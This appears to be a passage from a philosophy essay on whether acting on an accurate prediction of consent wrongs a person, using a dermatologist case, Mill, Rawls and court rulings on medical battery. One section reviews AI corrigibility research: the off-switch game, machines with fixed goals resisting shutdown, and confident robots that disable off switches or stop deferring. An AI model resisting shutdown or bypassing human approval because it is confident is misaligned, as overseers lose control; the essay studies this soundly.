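Agnes is a harder case for those who think the dermatologist should always ask. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's view that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", and that for this reason alone he must be the one to decide what to do with it. This reason does not depend on whether he cares. A woman who lent a friend ten pounds and no longer thinks about it is still owed the money, and Agnes may likewise have a claim she does not care about. The comparison is imperfect because the lender is ten pounds short, while Agnes is missing only a decision she had no wish to make.

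Cohen's defense of the claim to decide fits Joan better than Agnes. He describes a person who would rather be free to fail through her own decisions than have others protect her from failing. She may hold that others must not consider benefits she hasn't consented to when deciding what to do to her. Cohen thinks this view is reasonable, and that paternalism toward someone who holds it is objectionable whatever good it does. Agnes doesn't hold this view. Cohen also suggests that people may treat one another only in ways that everyone affected can reasonably accept. That is a reason against a law that treats Joan and Agnes alike, but a dermatologist who knows them both can treat them differently, and Agnes accepts how he treated her.

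Agnes may lose something she doesn't value now. Wall observes in *Autonomy and Options* that most people never make living autonomously a goal, though they may look back with satisfaction on having lived on their own terms. But a consequentialist can count that satisfaction among the results. Like authorship in Raz's sense, it hardly depends on one decision about a mole.

Suppose that ten years later Agnes has come to care about such things, reads her medical notes and is indignant. If her complaint is justified, it was presumably justified all along, since a change of mind cannot make a permissible act wrong. The dermatologist could say, "You didn't mind at the time," which many people would think a complete answer, and it is hard to show they are wrong. If Agnes has a complaint, it rests only on her authority over her body, because nobody frustrated her wishes, insulted her or left her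 worse off.

The consequentialist therefore has a strong case about Agnes and a weak one about Joan. The original story doesn't show which of the two Helen is more like. The dermatologist knew that Helen would say yes, but unless he also knew that she wouldn't mind not being asked, he hadn't predicted enough to justify his decision, even by consequentialist standards.

### Whether the unease is a mistake

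Some readers will still feel that the dermatologist wronged Agnes a little. Consequentialists can try to debunk this feeling by explaining where it comes from in a way that gives no reason to trust it. People learn to resent those who decide for them because the relatives, officials and salesmen who do so are often wrong or want something for themselves. That resentment has become a habit, so it arises even though the dermatologist is neither wrong nor self-serving.

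Conly argues similarly about paternalism. She thinks that people often resist interference because they sense that it wouldn't work, not because they see that it is degrading. She also holds that the strength of an intuition doesn't prove it correct. Someone who sees a white shape vanish into a wall at night may feel certain it was a ghost, but he should remember that he is exhausted and that the other person in the room saw nothing. Hanna likewise thinks that many complaints about paternalism are about paternalism done badly. He points out that even if seat belt laws once seemed insulting, hardly anyone feels insulted by them now.

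These points probably explain part of the unease. But people who wrongly or selfishly decide for others also take over decisions that aren't theirs, so ordinary experience doesn't show whether people have learned to resent the mistakes, the selfishness or the loss of the decision. Finding out requires cases that separate these, such as Bob's. His doctor was trying to do him good and gave him exactly what he wanted, and Bob was still annoyed. A debunker can attribute that to habit too, but if he does so in every such case, nothing could count against his explanation. The feeling that Tom did nothing wrong is open to the same kind of debunking, since it may come from ordinary friendships in which people have told each other to help themselves.

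Conly tests an intuition by whether it fits with a person's other beliefs, and the belief that the dermatologist should have asked fits well with beliefs about sex. Almost everyone thinks that correctly predicting someone's willingness doesn't permit sex with them if they haven't agreed. Enoch points out that people care a great deal about having the final say about sex, so a consequentialist can reply that nearly everyone is like Joan in this respect. But we seem to judge such an act wrong without first finding out whether the particular person minds. A consequentialist can explain this by saying that mistakes do such terrible harm that a strict rule is justified. Someone who thinks that each person has authority over her own body doesn't need that explanation, and can say that Agnes suffered a small version of the same wrong.

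### Promoting autonomy and respecting it

A consequentialist can also value autonomy for its own sake and ask how to promote it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Feinberg distinguished four meanings of the word: a capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Other people can promote the first three, but they have to respect a right. In bioethics, *Autonomy* describes a right to decide whether other people may do things to one's body. A patient can use it to refuse treatment that would help him or to volunteer for research that won't. Since he may use the right against his own interests, serving those interests isn't the same as respecting it.

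Darwall illustrates the difference between promoting and respecting autonomy with a case about three people. If you interfere with A's autonomy, B will be shocked into dropping a plan to interfere with C's in the same way. One interference will happen whatever you do. If autonomy is only a good to promote, you have no reason on balance to leave A alone. If A has a claim against you, you have a reason not to interfere with her, even though B will then interfere with C. Similarly, suppose a student doctor is appalled to see the dermatologist remove Helen's second mole without asking, and so asks her own next patient a question she would otherwise have skipped. The dermatologist has taken a decision from one patient and secured one for another, but Helen's claim, if she has one, is against him.

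He might even have promoted Helen's autonomy. Conly argues that when others take over choices people don't care about, those people can give more attention to the ones they do care about. If a thousand correct guesses about moles and groceries left Helen more time to think about her career, she might govern her life better. Someone who thinks she has a right to decide can accept this and still say it was up to her whether to give up small decisions to have more time for large ones.

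Consequentialists find this puzzling, because if interfering with people's decisions is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one interference that would prevent several. In *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, Railton doubts that appeals to respect can settle the dispute, since consequentialists have their own idea of respect, which is to count everyone's good equally and advance it as much as possible. By that standard the dermatologist respected Helen, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks respect requires leaving the decision to her.

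Pettit, a consequentialist, gives a reason to think that she did lose something. He argues that some goods depend on the attitude behind an act and on how the person would have behaved in other circumstances. You will think little of it if a colleague who used to work in your office wanders in absent-mindedly and looks through the papers on your desk, but you may seriously resent it if he is a snoop. A friend's help is worth more than a stranger's partly because your friend would also have helped if it had been inconvenient. You give someone respect, in Pettit's sense, by letting her make her own decisions across a wide range of circumstances. He also thinks that people can receive or miss out on such goods without knowing it at the time.

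The dermatologist would have left the mole alone if he had predicted a refusal, so he would have followed Helen's wishes in many different circumstances. But he didn't let her make the decision, because he wanted to avoid a ten-second inconvenience. On Pettit's account he seems to have withheld some respect from her, and since respect is one of the goods that make results better or worse, the results were slightly worse than if he had asked. This still doesn't give Helen a right to decide, because Pettit wants people to promote respect overall. If bypassing her had led to more respect among everyone else, Pettit would have to count that in the dermatologist's favour.

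## Consequentialist reasons to ask even when the prediction is accurate

A consequentialist can think that the dermatologist should have asked Helen without relying on Pettit's idea of respect, because more ordinary consequences, such as the mistakes that a habit of not asking would cause, may be reason enough. John Stuart Mill, who took happiness as the final standard in ethics, gave two of the best-known consequentialist arguments that adults should run their own lives. Accurate prediction weakens only one of them.

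### Mill's two arguments

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Those who interfere have to rely on general presumptions about what people want or need, which may be false and, even when true, may well be misapplied to a particular person. He thinks the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that the public will probably get it wrong. Mill was writing about people who overrule others, which the dermatologist didn't do, but his point about presumptions applies to anyone who guesses what someone wants. It loses force as the guesses improve.

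Mill's other argument is that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. He asks what someone would be worth as a human being if others steered him along a good path without his using these abilities. He also thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his day, of whom he had a low opinion, with machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this argument, since people get less practice at choosing when they have a better guide.

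However, this argument gives the dermatologist only a slight reason to ask. Helen would hardly have exercised her judgment by saying "yes, go ahead" from the table. Mill says people use these abilities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, and one decision about a mole makes almost no difference to that. A doctor who wanted to develop Helen's judgment would do better to teach her what a suspicious mole looks like.

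Mill lets people act on a wish they have only inferred when there is no time to ask. If a passer-by sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and can't warn him in time, Mill thinks she may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks she should only warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The dermatologist had time to ask, and the choice between removing a slightly suspicious mole and waiting also involves risk.

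### When asking is worth the trouble

A simple model puts these considerations together. Someone should ask when

(1 − p)L + v > c

Here p is the chance that the prediction is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, v is any value in being asked beyond the information it provides, and c is the burden of asking. The average loss from acting on the prediction is (1 − p)L, which asking avoids if the answer is reliable. Mill's argument about knowledge concerns p, and his argument about exercising one's abilities concerns v.

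Suppose that losing a mole she wanted to keep is as bad for a patient as losing £500, and that the time and trouble of asking are as bad as losing £2. If the dermatologist predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, the average loss from not asking is 0.01 × £500, or £5, so he should ask even if v is zero. If he is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the average loss is only 50p, and he should ask only if v is more than £1.50. With v at zero, asking and not asking are equally good when p is 0.996. Whether any real predictor is that accurate would have to be measured.

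The stakes matter as much as the accuracy of the prediction. If Nora turns out to need her book that afternoon, the loss might be £5. If Tom values the effort of walking down the corridor to ask her at 50p, he has reason to ask only when he is less than 90 per cent sure. But if a surgeon's mistake left a patient unable to have children, that might be as bad as losing £1 million. It would then be worth spending £2 on asking unless the surgeon was more than 99.9998 per cent sure. The sums are invented, but they help explain why a consequentialist can be relaxed about asking to use a book and very strict about asking before an operation.

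### What a high p leaves out

The dermatologist has to estimate p himself. If he thinks he is right 99.9 per cent of the time but is right only 99 per cent of the time, he believes he saves £1.50 on average when he doesn't ask, but he actually loses £3. He won't easily find out, because a patient who would have refused may go home and say nothing. To learn how accurate his predictions are, he has to write them down and then ask at least some patients. A consequentialist could let him ask fewer patients once he had a good record, but he would have to keep asking some, because his patients and their wishes would change.

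Mistakes also tend to fall on unusual people. If 990 patients in a thousand would agree to the removal and ten would refuse, a doctor who assumes that everyone agrees is right 99 per cent of the time, but he is wrong about the same ten people however often he treats them. Mill makes a similar point about customs, which may be sound in general and still not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. He says it is no easier to fit a person with a life than with boots, which must be made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse. People who refuse what almost everyone accepts may also have stronger reasons than most, such as a tendency to scar badly. If wrongly assuming their consent causes an average loss of £2,000 instead of £500, then even at 99.9 per cent accuracy the average loss per patient from not asking is £2, the same as the cost of asking.

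If a predictor could tell which people are unusual, the dermatologist could ask only them. This would be an improvement, and software trained on a person's own choices might do it better than a doctor who mostly knows what patients in general want. But the predictor could still miss someone who feels strongly about her moles and is ordinary in every recorded way.

A rule that lets doctors skip the question when they are sure also lets overconfident doctors skip it. Suppose a hospital lets doctors skip asking if they say they are 99.9 per cent sure what a patient wants. The careful doctors are that accurate, but the overconfident ones are right only 99 per cent of the time. If a wrong prediction costs £500 and asking costs £2, not asking costs an average of 50p per patient with careful doctors and £5 with overconfident ones. Once overconfident doctors treat more than a third of the patients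 who aren't asked, the average cost of not asking is above £2, and the hospital would do better to make every doctor ask, even if most of them are careful.

Asking can also change what people want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a standard proof of the value of information assumes that getting it changes only one's beliefs, but proposing something to a person may also change her preferences. When the dermatologist mentions the second mole, Helen might ask what would happen if he left it, and end up with a firmer view than he could have predicted. The change isn't always an improvement, since an anxious patient may agree to whatever her doctor suggests if he looks worried.

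The effect of never being asked may be larger. Mill complains that people who always follow custom and never consult their own inclinations end up with "no nature to follow". If people who rely on predictors lose their own wishes in the same way, the predictors will become more accurate partly because of this harm, since their users will have stopped wanting anything surprising. Neth mentions the AI researcher Stuart Russell's related worry that social media algorithms designed to maximize engagement have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

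Asking Helen also benefits the dermatologist's other patients. If they knew that he removed things whenever he felt sure they would agree, they would have to tell him in advance about everything they wanted to keep, or stay alert during procedures. Asking also leaves a record. Mill suggests that sellers of poison should write down the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He borrows Jeremy Bentham's phrase "preappointed evidence" for records made in case of a later dispute. A signed consent form works in much the same way. If the dermatologist recorded only his predictions and Helen complained, he could show why he had expected her to agree, but he couldn't point to anything she had said.

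### Rules and rule worship

Many of these reasons concern what happens when people make a habit of acting unasked, so a consequentialist may prefer to give the dermatologist a firm rule instead of a formula. This is indirect consequentialism, the view that good results are the final standard but that rules or habits often secure them better than case-by-case calculation. One form is rule consequentialism, whose full version chooses rules only for their good consequences and then uses them to determine which acts are wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). George Berkeley, arguably its first defender according to the entry, wrote in 1712 that the public good should guide people in framing rules, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

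The British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a related view. According to the profile *Richard Hare*, he distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, at which people follow everyday principles such as not stealing, from a critical level, at which they reason about which principles to have and what to do when those principles fail. Hare imagined an archangel, who knows every relevant fact, has no bias, and can always work out the best thing to do, and a "prole", who has to depend on intuitive principles. Real people are a mixture of the two and have to decide when to think like each. *Two-level utilitarianism* lists conflicts between principles and highly unusual situations among the cases that Hare thought called for critical thinking. Finding a second mole on a patient who is awake and able to answer is neither, so by Hare's standards the dermatologist should have asked.

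McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that intuitive rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes. Even the dermatologist might say that "ask before you cut" conflicts with "don't alarm patients" and "don't make them come back". If he must calculate whenever such rules conflict, he will be calculating most of the day. Hare's defenders can reply that doctors should learn to treat asking as a rule that overrides mere convenience. Another worry is that someone who follows a principle only because it is useful will not hold to it very firmly, so a doctor who thinks of asking this way may quickly give it up when he feels sure.

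Good prediction makes this worry more serious. Hare's case for everyday rules depends largely on people's ignorance and bias, and an accurate predictor removes some of the ignorance. The dermatologist becomes more like Hare's archangel, but only in knowing what Helen will say. He may still misjudge how often he is right, and he may still prefer not to ask because he is in a hurry.

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) defends rules differently, by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of an act within it. If a boy asks why a particular man went to jail yesterday, his father can answer that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, his father can answer that it protects the public. The benefits of punishment justify having the practice, but a judge may not jail an innocent man on the grounds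 that it would be beneficial.

Rawls imagines an institution called "telishment", which lets senior officials frame an innocent man when they think this would be best for society. He asks who would check the officials, and how people could tell whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be framed next. Rawls thinks nobody could justify such an institution, though a single useful frame-up may sound defensible. Letting doctors operate without asking when they are sure what a patient wants is much less sinister, but it raises the same questions. Each doctor would judge his own certainty, and patients couldn't tell whether he had been careful or hasty.

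Promising is a closer parallel to consent. Rawls holds that someone who breaks a promise can't defend himself by saying that breaking it was best on the whole, because the point of promising is to give up the right to decide on that basis, though he may be able to plead that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences. The practice of consent could work similarly. Someone who acted without asking could defend himself by saying that the other person was unconscious and would have died, but not by saying that he was sure she'd say yes.

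Rawls's argument doesn't settle which defences the practice of consent should allow. A reformer could propose a new defence for doctors whose predictions have passed a strict test. Whether this would improve the practice depends on the considerations about overconfidence, unusual patients and trust. But Rawls's argument does rule out the dermatologist adopting the reform by himself in the middle of an operation.

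Rawls also discusses an objection from W. D. Ross about promises that nobody else knows of, such as one that a son makes to his dying father. Breaking such a promise would not damage the practice of promising, but the promise seems as binding as any other. Similarly, if Helen will never learn that the dermatologist could have asked her, he does not need to ask in order to keep her trust. Rawls replies that the son was never entitled to weigh the effects of breaking his promise. This reply is persuasive about promises because the son bound himself by making one. It is less obvious what binds the dermatologist to ask, unless it is his role as a doctor or some claim that Helen already had.

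The classic objection to firm rules is that keeping them can be "rule worship". Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, considers someone who has worked out the consequences, fully trusts that his calculations are impartial, and knows that breaking a generally useful rule will have better results this time. Smart thinks it is superstitious to keep the rule if it was only ever a means to good results. Allan, in *John Rawls*, attributes the same position to act utilitarians, who judge each act directly by its results. On their view, someone who could determine all the consequences infallibly should put the act before the rule and amend the rule to fit.

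One reply is that people are rarely in the position Smart describes, and that overconfident people will all think they are in it. A doctor who keeps asking because he distrusts his own certainty is not worshipping a rule. *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* develops another reply, that rule consequentialism doesn't really compete with act consequentialism. On this view, rule consequentialism is a "second-order" theory, based on a view about what morality is for, and it could help decide between act consequentialism and its rivals.

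The reply that people should distrust their own predictions is convincing as advice, but it doesn't quite fit the central case, where the dermatologist was right. An indirect consequentialist can say that he broke a rule worth having and that he was lucky, or at least couldn't know that he wasn't. But the rule is worth having mostly because other patients would be harmed if doctors ignored it. Any of his patients could then make Helen's complaint equally well, even though hers was the arm he cut.

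### A machine that asks only while it is unsure

AI researchers have studied a formal version of this problem. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that instead aims to do what is best for a particular person by her own standards, without knowing exactly what those are. The robot has three options. It can carry out an action at once, which benefits her by an unknown amount U. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off. Its incentive to defer is the average result of proposing minus the average result of the better alternative:

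Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

E stands for the average over what the robot thinks U might be, and π(U) is the chance that she allows the action when it is worth U to her. If she always allows actions that are good for her and stops those that are bad for her, the formula becomes

Δ = min{Pr(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}

If the robot expects the action to be good for her on average, the second quantity is smaller. It is the chance that the action would be bad for her multiplied by how bad it would then be, which equals (1 − p)L in the asking model. The game leaves out v and c, so in effect asking has no drawbacks and is valuable only for the information it provides.

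Neth takes an example from Russell in which Rob, a robot assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, then booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 and the incentive to ask is 8. If Rob is more confident that she would want the booking, and puts its value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The incentive falls to 0.5, even though Rob still thinks there is one chance in ten that she would refuse. If he is certain that the booking is worth exactly 40 to her, both options are worth 40 and the incentive is zero.

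That assumes Alice never makes a mistake. If Rob is certain and there is a 5 per cent chance that she will refuse by mistake, asking is worth 38 and Rob does better by booking without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty will defer only to a perfectly rational person. Their example of justified refusal to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a person who makes occasional errors, and a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, they derive

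Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where μ is the robot's best guess of U, σ² measures its uncertainty, π′(U) is how sharply her approval rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Without uncertainty the first term disappears, and nothing is left that could make asking worthwhile. Making the robot as uncertain as possible is no solution. Its uncertainty should match its evidence, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use.

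Later researchers have mostly found that the robot defers less reliably once the game becomes more realistic. Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that small changes, such as adding a penalty for feedback or repeating the game, can stop the robot from deferring. If its incentive to defer is 0.5, any penalty above 0.5 is enough. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the burden of asking from the person's burden of checking properly. If she approves the proposal without checking it, asking has added a burden and gained nothing. Competition could make waiting even less worthwhile. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether machines that would each defer on their own still do so when there are several of them, since each may expect another to act first.

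Alice's answers may also be misleading, because Rob might mishear her or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth calculates that in the more confident hotel example, Rob does better by booking without asking if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading. This can be true even when her answers are far more reliable than Rob's prediction, which is only 90 per cent sure, because on average a mistaken refusal would lose her a booking worth 45, while an unwanted booking would leave her only 5 worse off. Neth adds that a machine built to be especially wary of bad outcomes might reasonably prefer not to learn the answer.

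*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a machine and a person who each know something the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system she has. Running the right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system is worth −1, and running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, and the average is 1. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can do better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

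This result depends on the assistant being unable to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it knows, the other can make every decision without any loss. The dermatologist could have told Helen about the mole in a sentence, and she would then have been the better informed of the two. But they also prove that a machine never needs to defer if it already observes everything the person observes, which is close to the position of a perfect predictor.

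Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A good predictor is such a source, so a machine that could learn Alice's taste in hotels from her past bookings would have less reason to wait for her decision.

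Some researchers conclude that deference should not depend on how uncertain the machine is about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) holds that an off switch should still work if designers have made mistakes in the machine's beliefs or goals, which determine how sure it is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making deference a separate goal with higher priority than being useful. The difference between these proposals and the off-switch game resembles Groll's distinction between orders and expert testimony. In the game, the robot treats Alice's answer as testimony about what she wants, and has no use for it once it has better evidence. A machine with deference as a separate goal would ask her about the hotel even if it were certain she would say yes, and she would have to put up with the interruption.

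## What courts have done with beneficial treatment nobody authorized

If Helen sued her dermatologist for removing the second mole, her lawyer would probably call it a battery. In common-law countries, battery is the civil wrong of intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without consent or other legal justification. Judges have ruled on such claims against careful, well-meaning doctors for more than a century, so they have had to decide whether a good result, or the likelihood that the patient would have agreed, makes up for not asking.

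### The wrong ear

Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about trouble with her right ear. According to the state Supreme Court's 1905 opinion in *Mohr v. Williams* (Justia), Williams found a polyp and probably some diseased bone in that ear, and Mohr agreed to an operation to remove them. He couldn't examine her left ear properly because something was blocking it, and she went into hospital believing it was healthy. Once she was unconscious, he examined the left ear again and found it in a worse state than the right, with dead bone in its inner wall. A second doctor, there at Mohr's request, confirmed this. Williams decided that the right ear didn't need the operation after all and operated on the left.

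Williams operated skilfully on Mohr's left ear, though she claimed that he had greatly impaired her hearing. She sued for assault and battery, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that order but also refused to give judgment for Williams. The judges accepted that the operation was "of a generally beneficial nature", but reasoned that a patient who weighs the risks and agrees to an operation in effect makes a contract that authorizes the surgeon to do only what she agreed to. If Mohr had not consented to surgery on her left ear and there was no emergency, Williams had committed a battery, even though he meant well and made no medical mistake.

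At the new trial the jury awarded Mohr $3,500. The trial judge gave judgment for Williams anyway, apparently because he thought the evidence proved an emergency. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed in *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), noting that Williams had noticed the obstruction in the left ear and then done nothing about it for nearly three weeks, which was hard to reconcile with an emergency. The court left Williams free to ask for another trial.

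Of the well-known cases, Mohr's is the closest to Helen's, because Mohr had not refused anything. Williams also had some reason to think she would agree, since she had already accepted the same operation on what turned out to be her better ear, but he could have let her wake up and asked her. Neither opinion makes his liability depend on whether she would have agreed.

### A famous sentence in a lost case

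In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered a New York hospital with a stomach complaint, and some weeks later a doctor found a lump. By her account, the doctors said they couldn't tell what it was without examining her under ether. She agreed but told them there must be no operation, and repeated this to a night nurse and the doctor who gave her the gas. The surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The surgeon, the house doctor and many of the nurses contradicted her story.

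In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that any mentally competent adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault and is liable in damages. Courts and textbooks have quoted the sentence ever since, but Schloendorff lost because she had sued the hospital rather than the surgeon.

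Charitable hospitals in New York were not liable for their doctors' negligence, and judges had given two reasons for this. The first was that a patient who accepts charity gives up the right to sue the charity over its staff's mistakes. Cardozo held that this didn't apply to Schloendorff because, on her account, she had forbidden the operation and so had given up nothing. He held that the second reason did apply. The hospital found doctors for its patients but didn't direct their treatment, so the doctors were not its servants and were alone responsible for what they did. He said much the same of nurses, who follow the doctors' orders. He also found that the hospital's managers had no warning. When a nervous patient insisted at midnight that she had come only for an examination, the nurse had no reason to suspect that an eminent surgeon would operate against the patient's wishes. He worried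 that a different ruling might lead charities to protect themselves by doing less.

The trial judge directed a verdict for the hospital, so no jury decided whether Schloendorff had agreed to the operation, and the appeal judges had to assume that her account was true, "even if improbable". Chervenak, McCullough and Chervenak (2015), in *Surgery without consent or miscommunication*, suggest that the doctors may have misunderstood her. If her account was true, she had refused the operation and was much worse off after it, so the case is a poor test of how courts view treatment that the patient would have welcomed.

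### The card in the purse

On 30 June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, unconscious, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a head-on collision that killed her husband. A nurse found a card in her purse on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. She had signed the card, but it was not dated or witnessed. David Shulman, the family doctor on duty in the emergency department, first gave her fluids that contained no blood. When her blood pressure dropped sharply and she kept bleeding, he decided that she needed a transfusion to survive and gave it himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived, objected strongly and signed a document prohibiting transfusions, but Shulman continued them. Malette recovered well and sued him.

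The trial judge found that Shulman had been competent and conscientious throughout and may well have saved Malette's life, but still held him liable for battery and awarded her $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld both the ruling and the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

Shulman defended himself partly with a prediction of his own, that Malette might have changed her religious beliefs, signed the card under pressure from her family, or accepted blood if a doctor had told her she might die without it. Justice Robins, writing for the court, replied that no evidence supported these doubts, and that her carrying the card was itself a sign that she still meant it. If there had been real evidence against the card, Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient. Shulman also argued that nobody can validly refuse treatment until a doctor has explained the risks. Robins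 rejected this because Malette's instructions were meant for situations in which no doctor could explain anything to her. He added that if a doctor obeys such a card and the patient dies, her family can't sue him on the grounds that she would have accepted the blood.

Malette resembles Enoch's Unconscious Christian Scientist, but the court decided it mainly on different grounds. Enoch looked at how deeply the patient's refusal was tied to who she was. Robins mentioned Malette's religious values but relied mostly on her right to decide, which he said also covers choices that others think foolish. By that reasoning, a card refusing blood out of a fear of needles would probably have bound Shulman too. In Enoch's terms, the court was protecting Malette's sovereignty more than her non-alienation.

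### A hundred pounds

In February 2001 an English social worker, known in court as Ms B, had a bleed in her spinal cord that left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to turn it off. In April two psychiatrists concluded that she lacked the capacity to decide, but on 8 August another found that she had it, and the hospital accepted his finding. Her doctors still weren't willing to turn the ventilator off. They offered to reduce its support over about three weeks, and not to restore it if she couldn't breathe unaided. She refused because this would take so long and would not include painkillers.

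In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss of the England and Wales High Court held that Ms B had been competent since August and that the trust running the hospital had treated her unlawfully from then on. Whether ventilation was in Ms B's best interests was irrelevant, since a competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason or none. The judge praised the staff for their devotion and high standard of care, but blamed the trust for not resolving the matter quickly. She said that doctors who can't bring themselves to carry out a competent patient's wishes have a duty to find others who will. She also said she would make a small award of damages, which came to £100, along with £55,000 in agreed costs, according to The Independent's *Miss B*.

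Lawyers call such a token award nominal damages. Courts award them to recognize that someone violated a right when there is no loss to compensate, or when the claimant wants only a declaration that the act was wrong. Ms B's lawyers had asked for nominal damages, so the £100 doesn't show how seriously the judge took what had happened to her.

Another English case is more relevant to people who would have ended up in the same position anyway. Counsel's *Bostridge v Oxleas NHS Foundation Trust* reports that a mental health trust unlawfully detained a patient for 442 days. The Court of Appeal held that he had lost nothing and was entitled only to nominal damages, because the trust would have detained him lawfully if it had noticed its mistake. A court that reasoned the same way about Helen might find that the dermatologist had violated her rights and award her next to nothing, because she would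 have the scar either way. But the comparison isn't exact, because the trust could have lawfully detained its patient without his agreement, while the dermatologist needed Helen's.

Damages need not be small when the treatment helped the patient. Shulman asked the appeal court to reduce Malette's award to a nominal sum because his care had been competent, the outcome was good and he had acted in good faith. Robins thought this argument had some force, but he upheld the award because the trial judge had found that the transfusions caused Malette mental and emotional suffering. Helen would find it hard to claim such suffering, since she was pleased with the result.

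### Why skill and good intentions are no defence

A doctor can answer a charge of negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, by showing that he worked skillfully. That doesn't answer a civil claim of battery, because a person commits battery by intentionally touching someone without permission, even if he means no harm. Williams's lawyers argued that he couldn't have committed an assault without malice or carelessness. The Minnesota judges replied that this confused a claim for damages with a criminal prosecution, which does require proof of unlawful intent.

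Benefit is no defence because the action protects a person's control over her body as well as her health. If a doctor could escape liability by showing that the treatment had helped, a patient's refusal would bind the doctor only when he was medically wrong. Robins wrote that patients' right to decide would then be meaningless. The judges in Mohr's case allowed benefit and good faith to count only in setting the amount of damages. The law therefore separates whether the doctor was entitled to act from how things turned out, much as Ripstein does with the stranger who naps in your bed and leaves no trace.

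A court would hold the dermatologist liable, but that doesn't prove he wronged Helen morally. Judges need rules that work when the two sides tell different stories. If "I knew she would agree" were a defence to battery, nearly every surgeon who did more than the patient had agreed to could plead it, and the patient would have to prove what she would have said if asked. So someone who thinks a correct guess harms nobody can still support a strict legal rule. The absence of liability doesn't prove that the patient wasn't wronged, either. Schloendorff lost her case even though Cardozo, taking her story as true, described the operation as a wrong.

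These cases also give a lopsided picture of what happens when doctors act without asking. Malette and Ms B had both refused the treatment, Schloendorff said that she had, and Mohr believed that the surgeon had damaged her hearing. A patient whose doctor correctly guessed what she wanted is usually pleased, or never learns that there was anything to ask. Even if she is annoyed, few people would go to court for £100, especially if they might have to pay legal costs like those in Ms B's case. Wrong guesses are therefore much more likely to reach a judge than right ones, so we can't tell from the number of lawsuits how often doctors guess well. The claim that the dermatologist would be liable is an inference from the general rules, though a fairly safe one.

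### When doctors may act without asking

A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. Robins quotes a standard American textbook on torts, by Prosser and Keeton, which sets out the conditions:

1. The patient is unconscious or unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
2. Waiting for consent would expose her to a risk of serious injury or death that prompt treatment would avoid.
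3. A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

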